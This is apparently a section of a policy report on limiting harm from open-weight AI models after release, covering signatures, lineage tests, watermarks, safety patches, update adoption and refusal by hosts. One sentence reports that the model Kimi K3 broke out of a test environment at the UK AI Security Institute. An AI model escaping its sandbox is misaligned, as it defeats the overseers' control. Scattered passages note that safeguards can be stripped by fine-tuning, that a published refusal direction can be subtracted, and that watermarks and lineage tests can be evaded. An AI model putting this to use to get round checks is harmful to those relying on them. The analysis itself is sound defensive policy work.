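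The flags in this study also concern malicious code and backdoors, not dangerous capabilities. Developers have a selfish reason to avoid a model that might take over their computer, but less reason to replace one that works well for them and could help someone else commit a crime. If many ignore warnings about malicious code, they will probably pay even less attention to warnings about dangerous capabilities.

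### What a signature proves

Unlike an advisory, a digital signature lets users check who published a file. The developer hashes each file of a model and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. A user can then recompute the hashes, compare them with the list, and check the signature with the developer's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the list came from whoever holds the secret key, and nobody has changed the files since it was signed.

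The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA uses it to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Checking the signatures is less common. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies running models still have to set up the check themselves. Red Hat supplies a tool that can check the signature before a model starts.

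Signatures would help most against imitations. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter, for example, could not have signed it with OpenAI's key. A user whose software required that signature would not have installed it.

Signatures do much less to contain a harmful model. A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, and someone who strips a model's safeguards can sign the result too. If a developer withdraws a release, the signature on existing copies normally remains valid, so a mirror can still offer them as genuine. A quantized copy loses the original signature because its files are different. Since many home users run quantized copies made by volunteers, a rule that allowed only models signed by the original developer would exclude a lot of harmless use.

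Signatures are more useful for the advisories themselves. A false advisory could get a competitor's model blocked at many companies within hours, so anyone who acts on advisories automatically should check who signed them.

### Finding the parent of an altered model

When somebody fine-tunes or quantizes a model, its hashes change, but most of its parameters stay close to their old values. Lineage tests use this similarity to work out which model another one came from. They are needed because uploaders often don't name the parent model. An earlier study cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

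Bin Adil and Aamir built a free program that tests a model without downloading all of it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. A fixed rule decides which positions to sample, so two models of the same shape give samples from the same places. The program then compares the two sets of numbers, x and y:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The result is close to 1 if the two models' parameters follow nearly the same pattern, and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. A quantized copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A hash comparison would have shown only that all three files were different.

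The program also makes three other comparisons, including one designed to work even after certain rearrangements of the parameters. It combines all four into a probability that the model descends from each candidate parent. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything from 0.50 up to 0.90 as suggestive.

In the main test, Bin Adil and Aamir used 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent. The program picked the right parent every time. It also made 107 comparisons with models from other families, and none of them reached 0.90. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66. (The paper also says that no score fell between 0.50 and 0.90, which the 0.66 contradicts.)

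These results are good, but they come from a small test by the program's own makers. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. If a platform scanned them all and wrongly matched 1%, it would have 29,000 false matches to review. At two minutes per model, the scan would take one computer about 11 years, or a hundred computers about 40 days.

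That is feasible for a large company, but Casper and colleagues considered tracing lineage across a whole platform impractical with the methods they reviewed, because it would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Bin Adil and Aamir avoid most of these comparisons by testing each model only against a reference set of 37 base models, so the program can find only descendants of those 37 unless somebody adds more.

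Merged models are a partial success. Most merging methods roughly add up the parents' parameters in fixed proportions, so the samples should add up in the same way:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, where α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

The maker of one model had published its parents' proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the program needs a list of possible parents, and if that list is incomplete, it can produce proportions that don't describe how the model was made.

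Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its parameters without changing its behaviour, which defeats three of the program's four comparisons. They can also train a new model on the old one's answers, a method called distillation, which leaves no similarity in the weights to find.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether models are related by comparing their weights after removing the structure that all models of a similar design share. In a case study of ten public models, the test correctly identified three as related to LLaMA-2 and seven as unrelated. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that returns a set of a model's likely relatives while controlling the rate of false attributions. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set included them 96% of the time.

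If an online service doesn't reveal its model, outsiders can't test the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the service's output instead. A language model retains traces of the order of its training texts, and later texts leave stronger traces. A developer who knows that order can look for the traces in the output. This could help show that a company was still using a model it claimed to have dropped.

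The main problem with using any of these tests for containment is that they show which model another was derived from, but not whether it is dangerous. They identify both a version of Llama with its safeguards removed and a Llama-based customer-service assistant as descendants of Llama. A platform could add the stripped version to the reference set, but it differs so little from the original that the test may not show which of the two a model was derived from. Lineage tests are therefore best for narrowing a search. If a base model is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities, a platform could use the tests to find its undeclared derivatives, then check whether those derivatives refuse harmful requests.

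### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can also mark a model before release. Some watermarks alter the weights so that the model's text has a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can measure. *OpenStamp* is a recent example. A detector of this kind compares how likely each word is under the marked model and under the unmarked original:

evidence = sum over all words of log(P marked / P original)

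If the total is high enough, the detector concludes that the marked model wrote the text.

In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested OpenStamp on two 7-billion-parameter models. After they quantized the models to 8 bits or removed 30% of the parameters, the detector still recognised between 85.6% and 94.8% of the texts. After a short fine-tuning of 500 steps, it recognised only 28.8% of the texts from one model and 11.6% from the other. It made no false identifications in 500 texts from each unmarked model.

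The watermark survives quantization well but fine-tuning poorly. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways people remove safeguards, and it could erase most of the watermark even if the person doing it didn't know the watermark was there.

The low detection rates matter less if the investigator can collect many texts. If each text independently had a 28.8% chance of detection, the detector would flag at least one of ten texts 97% of the time. At 11.6%, it would do so 71% of the time. Real texts from the same model aren't fully independent, and the chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of texts. But an investigator who can repeatedly query a suspicious online service is in a much better position than one with a single fake news article.

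*OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after a model has been trained to follow instructions, the mark can remain strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions. An investigator should therefore ask the model to continue a passage as well as answer questions.

Merging made another watermark much harder to detect. *MarkTune* (2025) reports a detection rate of 96.4% for an unmodified model, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Detection fell to 75.4% after 8-bit quantization and to 58.4% after merging with another model.

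Developers appear to use such marks rarely. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any technique for tracing the model in the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and model families. Some developers may use watermarks without saying so. But a developer that didn't mark a model before release can't add a watermark to the copies people already have.

### Who acts on a warning

Advisories are one of the few measures that can affect existing copies of a model, and organisations that keep an inventory of their models benefit most from them. A bank that records the hash and location of every model it runs can check a new advisory in minutes, find copies it already has, and block further downloads. Without such a record, the bank first has to find out which teams downloaded which models, and may miss one inside a product it bought.

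Even a careful organisation can keep a bad version by accident. Hugging Face recommends that developers fix their downloads to one version of a model, so that nobody can change the files without their knowledge. But the program will then keep requesting that version after a warning until somebody edits the code.

Small projects rarely keep inventories, so warnings have to reach them some other way. Nguyen and colleagues found that many AI programs rely on the same few functions to download models from Hugging Face. If these functions checked a list of advisories, they could warn thousands of developers at their next download without each project installing anything extra. The warning might not appear when a program uses a saved copy, and developers could turn it off, but this seems the easiest improvement to make.

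The share of copies a platform can recognise by hash depends on how people share the model. In the earlier example of 52 files, a platform that had hashes only for the original five would recognise about 10% of the files. It might recognise nearly all copies of image adapters that archivists share unchanged, at least until uploaders learn to alter the files. The first search would probably find the most, so a platform should collect all its matches before it removes anything or announces the policy, because an early announcement would give uploaders time to prepare.

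Private holders can ignore hash lists, signatures and advisories. A hobbyist who runs models at home might remove one that contains malware if the warning appears in the program they use. Someone who chose a model because it has no safeguards would learn nothing new from an advisory about their absence.

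## Patches and replacement versions

A warning about a model is more useful if it comes with a corrected version. Most phones and browsers install fixes automatically. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix too, but people who hold the weights have to find it, install it and accept any side effects.

### Forms of fix

The most thorough fix is a complete set of new weights. Users have to download everything again (about 65 GB for gpt-oss-120b) and check that their software still behaves as it did. A smaller fix is not enough for some faults. Casper and colleagues report that dangerous knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so the surest remedy is to filter the training data and train again. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training took, but the developer would have to pay for the training a second time.

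Developers can also train an existing model to "unlearn" a subject, which costs far less. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples reversed the unlearning.

An adapter is a smaller download. The common kind, LoRA, leaves each of the model's weight matrices alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

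patched W = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together contain about 131,000. The user loads the adapter alongside the model and can remove it.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested an even smaller fix, a learned prefix of 50 artificial words that the software puts in front of every prompt. For Llama-2-7B, each word is a list of 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch is 204,800 numbers, or about 0.4 MB. The researchers collected answers from a safer model and trained the prefix until the flawed model imitated them. They then trained it further so that the flawed model would prefer those answers to its own. They did not need the safer model's weights.

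The table gives their results for toxic language on Llama-2-7B.

| Fix | Numbers added | Training time | Extra running cost | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

The prefix did as well as the smaller adapter and nearly as well as the larger one. Its advantage in computation at run time is less certain than the table suggests, because a LoRA adapter adds none once users merge it into the weights. The prefix also left much of the problem in place. In another test on the same model, 43% of prompts still drew a toxic answer, down from 100%.

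Patches for different faults did not combine well. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. When they averaged the two, the toxic share went back to 100%. When they trained a second prefix to go behind the first, it was 83%. The best compromise was to continue training the first prefix on both problems, which removed most of the gender bias but left the toxic share at 58%. They nevertheless write in their conclusion that joining patches works. A developer who finds a new fault every few months would therefore have to retrain the existing patch and retest all the earlier fixes each time, rather than just publish another small file.

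The easiest fix is to change the prompt template or the standing instructions, which are a few kilobytes of text. This works well for faults in how software formats a conversation. It is less effective against harmful content. Arif and colleagues saw only modest improvements when they put a plain instruction such as "Generate safe responses" before each prompt. Derivatives usually have their own copy of the template, so a change on the original model's page doesn't alter theirs.

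A separate filter is a second model, like the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5. The user has to store it, keep it in memory and wait for it to run on every request. But it works unchanged on any derivative, because it examines the text, not the weights.

Users can avoid any of these fixes by keeping the old weights, not loading the adapter, restoring the old template or switching off the filter, and the developer will not know.

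### What derivatives inherit

Suppose a developer publishes a model with weights W, and somebody fine-tunes it, changing the weights to W + D. The developer later publishes a corrected version with weights W + F. The fine-tuned model still has weights W + D, so it keeps the old flaw.

The derivative's maker can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version, but needs the training data, some computing power and a reason to go back to an old project. Alternatively, anyone can add the correction to the derivative directly:

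patched derivative = W + D + F

This needs no training, but the two changes may interfere with each other, and the fine-tuning may have damaged the behaviour that the correction relies on.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found that 52,227 language models on the platform came from 299 base models, an average of about 175 per base. Companies often use such derivatives without knowing how they were trained, so they couldn't repeat the training on a patched base model.

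Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested whether one patch can serve a whole family of derivatives. They started with the official, instruction-tuned version of a small model, gave it harmful and harmless prompts, and recorded its internal activity. In the simplest version of the method, the difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing:

v = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

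Other researchers use such directions to remove a model's refusals. Han and Takahashi used them to strengthen refusals and turned the result into a small adapter. They made one adapter for each model family and attached it to the family's derivatives without further training.

Each model received four scores, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Before patching, eight relatives of the official Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points below it on refusing harmful requests. Patching them with the adapter raised that score by about 8.5 points, which put their average above the official model's score. Their willingness to accept harmless requests and their general ability changed little. Averaged over all four scores, the models had lost 4.2 points before patching and regained about 2.3.

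The results were worse for a family based on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The main fault of those derivatives was refusing too many harmless requests; on average, they had not become worse at refusing harmful ones. The adapter recovered about 36% of the overall loss, but improving safety reduced usefulness more than it did in the Llama family.

One of the eight "derivatives" also raises the Llama family's average safety loss. It is the raw model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and it scored 17.5 points below the official version. Without it, the average loss is only about 3.1 points. Another derivative, which had its refusals deliberately removed, scored just 1.9 points below the official version. Either the official model rarely refused to begin with, or the tests barely detect the kind of change that matters most for containment. Larger models may give different results.

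Still, the experiment suggests that derivatives can be patched without their makers' help. A volunteer or a hosting platform could offer one adapter for a family of models, and a company could attach it to a fine-tuned model whose history it doesn't know. Somebody would have to test each combination of adapter and model first, because an adapter that makes one derivative safer may make another refuse ordinary questions.

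### Why updates don't arrive by themselves

Software libraries usually have numbered versions, and a tool called a package manager can fetch the latest compatible one. Hugging Face has no official equivalent for models. As Ajibode and colleagues explain, developers typically put each release in its own repository and show the version, if at all, in the name. A program that requests the old name will keep getting the old model after a successor appears, with no signal that the two are related.

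The names don't help people much either. Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 naming practices and found no significant difference between the kinds of change that developers labelled as major and minor versions. A user who sees "v1.1" can't tell whether it fixes a dangerous fault or adds training data.

A developer could avoid this problem by replacing the files under the existing name. Projects that pin their downloads to one version would still get the old files. Pinning is standard security advice, but *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 47 (12%) of 401 fairly popular GitHub projects that rely on published models specified a version. Most of the others would presumably get the corrected files at their next fresh download, without anyone needing to read an announcement.

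That makes replacement in place the most effective way to update willing users, but new weights can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and a company that has tested a model doesn't want it replaced without warning. Developers already make many silent changes. In the study by Ajibode and colleagues, neither the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of changes to weight files. The more often replacements cause problems, the more projects will pin their versions and miss the next fix. A developer who replaces files should at least say what changed and keep the old version available to researchers, although misusers could then download it too.

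Finding every copy is also difficult, as it is with advisories. In 236 of the 401 projects (59%), the model's name appeared only in the source code, not in any configuration file or documentation, and more than half used several models.

People may also know about a fix but not want it. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Programming is a good example, because strong coding ability is valuable to ordinary customers but can also help an attacker. A security update to a software library usually leaves the library's functions unchanged, whereas a safer model may refuse some legitimate requests or do some tasks worse. The person who installs it accepts these drawbacks, while the benefit often goes to somebody else.

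### How often people switch

No published study appears to have measured how many users install a safety patch for an open-weight model. Arif and colleagues measured how well their patches work on models they had patched themselves, as did Han and Takahashi. The available evidence on whether anyone else would adopt such patches is indirect.

The closest evidence is about ordinary model changes. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 310 open-source projects after they first used a published model. They compared each release with the next, 2,814 pairs in all, to look for changes in the models the code loads, and did the same for software libraries.

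Models changed in 14.4% of the 2,814 pairs and libraries in 38.1%. For patches, the kind of change matters more than how often changes occur. Of the 1,426 model changes, 89% were additions, 8% were removals, and 3% replaced one model with another. Those replacements occurred in 25 pairs, less than 1% of the total. Among library changes, 39% were updates to a different version. Projects tend to collect models, and among those whose number of models grew, the typical project ended with twice as many as it started with.

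If developers treated a safer successor like any other new model, most would therefore keep the old one, perhaps alongside the new one. An urgent warning might persuade more of them to switch. But the study covered active projects with regular releases, and neglected projects probably change their models even less. It also compared names, so it would have missed new files published under an old name. It did not cover companies' private code, where a security team may insist on updates.

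Developers gave a reason for 328 of the model changes, which Banyongrakkul and colleagues sorted into 20 categories. None of the categories is about safety, although a safety fix could fall under updates from the original developer, which accounted for 11 changes. Of the 29 replacements with a stated reason, 17 were about performance or resources, such as speed and disk space, so a fix that makes a model slower would go against developers' usual reasons for replacing one. One developer switched models to avoid a licence agreement and a restricted download, so requiring an application form for the safer version could deter some people from using it.

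Download shares show a similar pattern, but less clearly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks the models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4% of downloads, and an archive copy of the same model came fifth with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than the top model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Both copies counted as new only because they were re-uploads of the 2022 model, which Runway had deleted. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were available on the same site.

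When the deletion broke software that used Runway's page, many people chose an identical copy of the old model, although it would have been natural to move to a newer one. This is stronger evidence of attachment to an old model than a large download count usually is. However, a single edit by the maintainer of a popular program could account for many of the copy's downloads, and the newer versions may have been too demanding for some people's computers. None of this was a refusal of a safety patch as such, but it shows how long a model can remain popular after its successors appear.

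For most models, downloads of the old and new versions are hard to compare directly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* mainly counts downloads within a year of a model's creation, because outdated software keeps fetching older models automatically. For example, the program vLLM, which runs language models, downloads a small older model called OPT-125M whenever it runs certain automated tests. So if half of all downloads are still of the flawed version, its developer can't conclude that half of the users are still exposed.

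### Coverage and misuse

Without measurements of uptake, invented numbers can still illustrate how hosted use and private copies contribute to it. Suppose that inference hosts carry 70% of a model's use and 90% of that use moves to a corrected version, while the other 30% is on private copies and 20% of that moves. Hosts are a good place to update a model because one change covers all their customers.

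coverage = (0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.69

The fix therefore covers 69% of use, which would be a good result for a voluntary measure. But if a third of hosted use runs on fine-tuned derivatives that nobody corrects, and 90% of the rest moves to the fixed version, the hosts contribute 42 percentage points instead of 63, and total coverage falls to 48%.

Now suppose that 90% of deliberate misuse happens on private copies, because misusers don't want a company to see what they are doing, and that none of these misusers installs the fix. The other 10% goes through hosts, where 90% of it moves to the corrected version.

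coverage of deliberate misuse = (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0) = 0.09

The same fix covers 69% of all use but only 9% of deliberate misuse, and better publicity would do little to raise the second figure. If uptake among private users doubled to 40%, overall coverage would rise to 75%, but coverage of misuse would stay at 9% as long as none of the new adopters were misusers. A misuser who loses access through a host can also switch to a private copy of the old version, which works just as well.

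A patch is worth releasing even if criminals ignore it, because withholding it would leave everyone else with the flaw. Most companies and many hobbyists will want a correction if the model they use flatters users in distress, insults customers or gives dangerous medical advice. They may have inherited the fault from a base model without knowing it. For harm of this kind, 69% coverage could reduce harm by roughly 69% if the fix works completely, and by proportionately less if it doesn't.

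The case for a patch is much weaker when the fault is that the model will help someone commit a crime. A better refusal can stop an impulsive user of a hosted service. But a person who runs the model themselves and wants the harmful answer has no reason to install the patch, and can often fine-tune the correction away if only the corrected version is available. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their adapter withstands attackers who tailor their attacks to it or have access to the weights, and they warn that publishing such adapters carries risks. Someone could presumably subtract the published direction instead of adding it. However, free tools for removing refusals already exist, so the patch may add little to what that person can already do.

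A model's developer can get more users to adopt a safer version by improving it in other ways too. Developers who use models replace them mainly for speed and lower resource use, so a fix built into a faster or more capable successor will probably spread further than the same fix released alone. It will take longer, because the successor has to be finished first. In the meantime, an adapter or filter could help users who want one. But people who prefer the old behaviour may still not adopt the safer successor if somebody soon publishes a version of it with the safeguards removed.

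## Refusal by cloud companies, inference hosts and app stores

Anyone with a download link and enough disk space can copy a model's weights, but running a large model takes expensive processors, which most people have to rent. A company that rents out processors or runs models for customers can refuse to serve a user, even one who already has the weights.

### Memory and rented machines

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's parameters in fast memory. The amount it needs is easy to calculate:

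memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The table applies this at 4 bits per parameter, a common precision for quantized copies. The last column assumes Nvidia's H100 processor, which has 80 GB of memory.

| Model size | Weights at 4 bits | Processors needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | an ordinary laptop will do |
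| 117 billion (gpt-oss-120b) | 59 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures are minimums, because the computer also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of simultaneous users. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies a price of about $25,000 per processor. At that price, the processors cost $175,000 for the trillion-parameter model and $450,000 for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Hobbyists can therefore run the 8-billion-parameter model at home, and a few can run gpt-oss-120b, but almost everyone who wants to use the two largest models has to rent computing power. Analysts expect few customers to run Kimi K3 on their own machines, according to Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon,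 Google over K3 revenue sharing*.

Someone without enough memory to hold the whole model could keep the weights on a disk and load only the parameters needed for each token (the unit of text that a model reads or writes). Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Helps Chinese Firm Accused by White House of Copying US AI*. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 52 GB, so a disk that reads 7 GB a second would need over 7 seconds for each token and about an hour for a 500-token answer. That might be tolerable for a single dangerous question, but not for an automated cyberattack that uses millions of tokens.

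Renting, however, can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute had several models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens per attempt. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse the largest open-weight models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and skill. At these prices, they will be right only if hosts turn away misusers with fewer resources.

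The hardware limit also weakens over time. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that developers can now compress capabilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

### What an inference host controls

An inference host runs the model, so every request passes through its software. It can decline to list a model. If it does list one, it can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, keep logs, limit each customer's use, replace the model with a corrected version, and close accounts. Ansari used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to assess 20 measures for monitoring and controlling models in use. At least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use for 15 of them.

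Ansari points out that fine-tuning doesn't affect controls outside the model. A host could therefore offer a model whose safeguards have been removed and still block requests for malware.

Customer checks vary in strength. All four companies can link a request to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from the full identity checks that banks make. Strict checks can exclude many people. In November 2026 Anthropic tightened its regional restrictions on Claude, and Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude* quotes an estimate that about 90% of active Russian accounts encountered them. Some users had to prove their identity, and fewer than 5% succeeded. The estimate comes from an employee of a Russian AI company, not from Anthropic. Claude is a closed model, but a host of open-weight models could make the same checks.

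Many customers don't want a host to keep logs. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but offers an option to keep none, and Google normally keeps its own for 90 days. Baseten, an inference host that offers Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 through Microsoft's Foundry service, advertises that it stores no prompts or responses, which suits a hospital or a law firm. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but without logs nobody can look back and notice a customer who asked for one harmless-looking part of an attack each day.

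Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative host and a user of low or medium ability. None of the 20 measures is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The evidence comes from four very large providers, two of which mainly sell their own closed models, so it shows little about smaller hosts. Amazon, at least, seems to treat open-weight models like closed ones. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3* reports that Kimi K3 runs under the same access controls, encryption and audit arrangements as the closed models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

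Some of these controls are for the customer's benefit, though. Foundry lets a customer's administrators block particular models. A bank that receives an advisory could use this control to stop all its staff from using a model on Foundry, but it won't stop a customer who wants the model.

Outsiders also can't easily verify which model a host is running. Some processors have a sealed area that can certify what software runs inside it, but Ansari found that none of the four companies offered this for hosted models. A regulator who asked a host to drop a model would have to trust the host's claim that it had done so or test the service's output for traces of the model.

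### What a processor rental hides

A customer can also rent bare processors and install the model themselves. The cloud company then knows who pays, how many processors they use and for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally know which model is running, whether somebody has removed its safeguards, or what the prompts contain. Round-the-clock use looks much the same to the company whether the model is answering shoppers' questions or writing phishing emails.

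*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could monitor more. For hosted models, it describes an automated system that would keep and inspect logs only after a precise detector flagged a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Monitoring rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer processes it. Even then, it is doubtful that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Critics have objected that even identity checks on cloud customers would conflict with privacy rules.

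Google's support for Kimi K3 falls between hosting the model and only renting out machines. Google lists the model in its catalogue and publishes tested set-up instructions, but customers run it on machines they rent. If Google removed the listing, a customer who already had the weights and the instructions could still set it up on the same kind of machine. Google would have to find out what the customer was running before it could object.

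Much computing is done on rented processors. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access to chips in overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

### How much use passes through hosts

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts and publishes how many tokens each model processes. In April 2026 Chinese developers had 52% of the tokens in a sample of its leading vendors, up from 15% a year earlier, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). The National Law Review reported that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had roughly 61% of all OpenRouter tokens by mid-2026. In July Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)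 reported that the top five models were all Chinese and open-weight. Chinese models still held the top three places in October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

These figures show that a lot of hosted use involves open-weight models, but not what share of open-weight use is hosted. OpenRouter's data cover only use that goes through a host, so they leave out models run on people's own computers. The 61% therefore can't serve as the first factor in reach, which is the share of use that passes the point of action.

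OpenRouter isn't typical of hosted use either. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles only 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens, but gives no method. Companies that buy directly from Amazon or OpenAI don't appear in the data. Programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to over half during 2025, and free promotions inflated some of the counts, as Dataconomy reported.

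Token counts also give a different picture from spending. CodeSOTA notes that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If the remaining 39% of tokens all cost ten times as much as the Chinese ones, the Chinese share of spending would be:

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.39 × 10) ≈ 0.14

Model size is probably a better guide to how much use passes through hosts. Most use of Kimi K3 presumably does, because so few people can run it themselves. The median downloaded model needs only about 0.2 GB at 4 bits, so its users can run it without anybody's permission. Large companies may prefer a host even for models they could run. Airbnb, for example, said its limited use of Chinese open-weight models goes through approved American vendors, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*.

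### Whether hosts refuse

There is no well-known case of a large cloud company refusing to host a prominent open-weight model because of its capabilities. Cloud companies had an opportunity to refuse Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, when the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable and of getting restricted Nvidia processors through third countries. The US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that did such things. Moonshot denied the claim about Fable.

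Google announced support for Kimi K3 days later. By 30 July Microsoft's customers could use it through another host, Fireworks, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). In September Amazon added it to Bedrock under a revenue-sharing deal, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026).

The accusations were about intellectual property and export rules, so this case doesn't show how hosts would respond to evidence of danger. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and no large host is known to have dropped the model because of it. Hosts earn money from popular models and lose customers to competitors if they refuse one. Microsoft and Google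 also signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Payment processors could push hosts towards refusal, as they did with Civitai, and so could laws that made hosts liable for misuse.

The closest case to a refusal involves Cursor, a coding tool whose Composer 2 model is built on a version of the Chinese model Kimi. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, reports that Cursor may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. The comparison is limited because Cursor builds a product on these models rather than acting as a general host, and its reason isn't safety.

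Hosts may often refuse models without saying so. They list only a small selection of the millions available, and a host that decides not to list a model stripped of its safeguards has no reason to announce the decision. But some hosts also run weights that customers upload, so a model missing from a host's catalogue may still be in use there.

Unusually, Moonshot has a say in which large companies host its model, because Kimi K3's licence requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue from running models for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to install corrected versions or withdraw a faulty model. Its talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google reportedly covered revenue, access to data and the auditing of token counts, but there is no sign that safety came up. It is unclear whether a court would enforce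 the licence, because weights may not be protected by copyright, but the cloud companies' decision to negotiate suggests that they take the licence seriously.

### DeepSeek's app in South Korea

In February 2025 South Korea's data protection authority had the DeepSeek chatbot temporarily removed from the country's app stores. It had found that DeepSeek was transferring users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The app returned after DeepSeek addressed the authority's concerns about transparency.

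The removed app sent users' messages to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek's weights were separate files that stayed available on Hugging Face and elsewhere throughout. A Korean company could download them and run the model on its own machines without sending DeepSeek any data. Removing the app therefore addressed the authority's concern about where data went, but it would have done very little to keep the model's abilities from people in South Korea.

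Removing an app from a store mainly affects new downloads, since an installed app normally keeps working unless its developer or a network operator blocks it. Stores have more influence over apps that give a dangerous model a convenient interface, such as apps for undressing people in photographs. Many phone users would never install a model any other way. On desktop computers, people can install software directly from the web to run models.

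### Where refused users go

The main objection to refusal is that it sends users to less careful hosts. OpenRouter makes this especially easy because it can pass requests to another host when one drops a model, and the customer may not notice. According to OpenRouter, it sent most requests to the cheapest host until recently, and now also considers speed and reliability.

Refusal also works poorly when hosts decide separately. Suppose that ten hosts offer a model and each has a 90% chance of dropping it when asked (an invented and rather optimistic figure). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one keeps it is:

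1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

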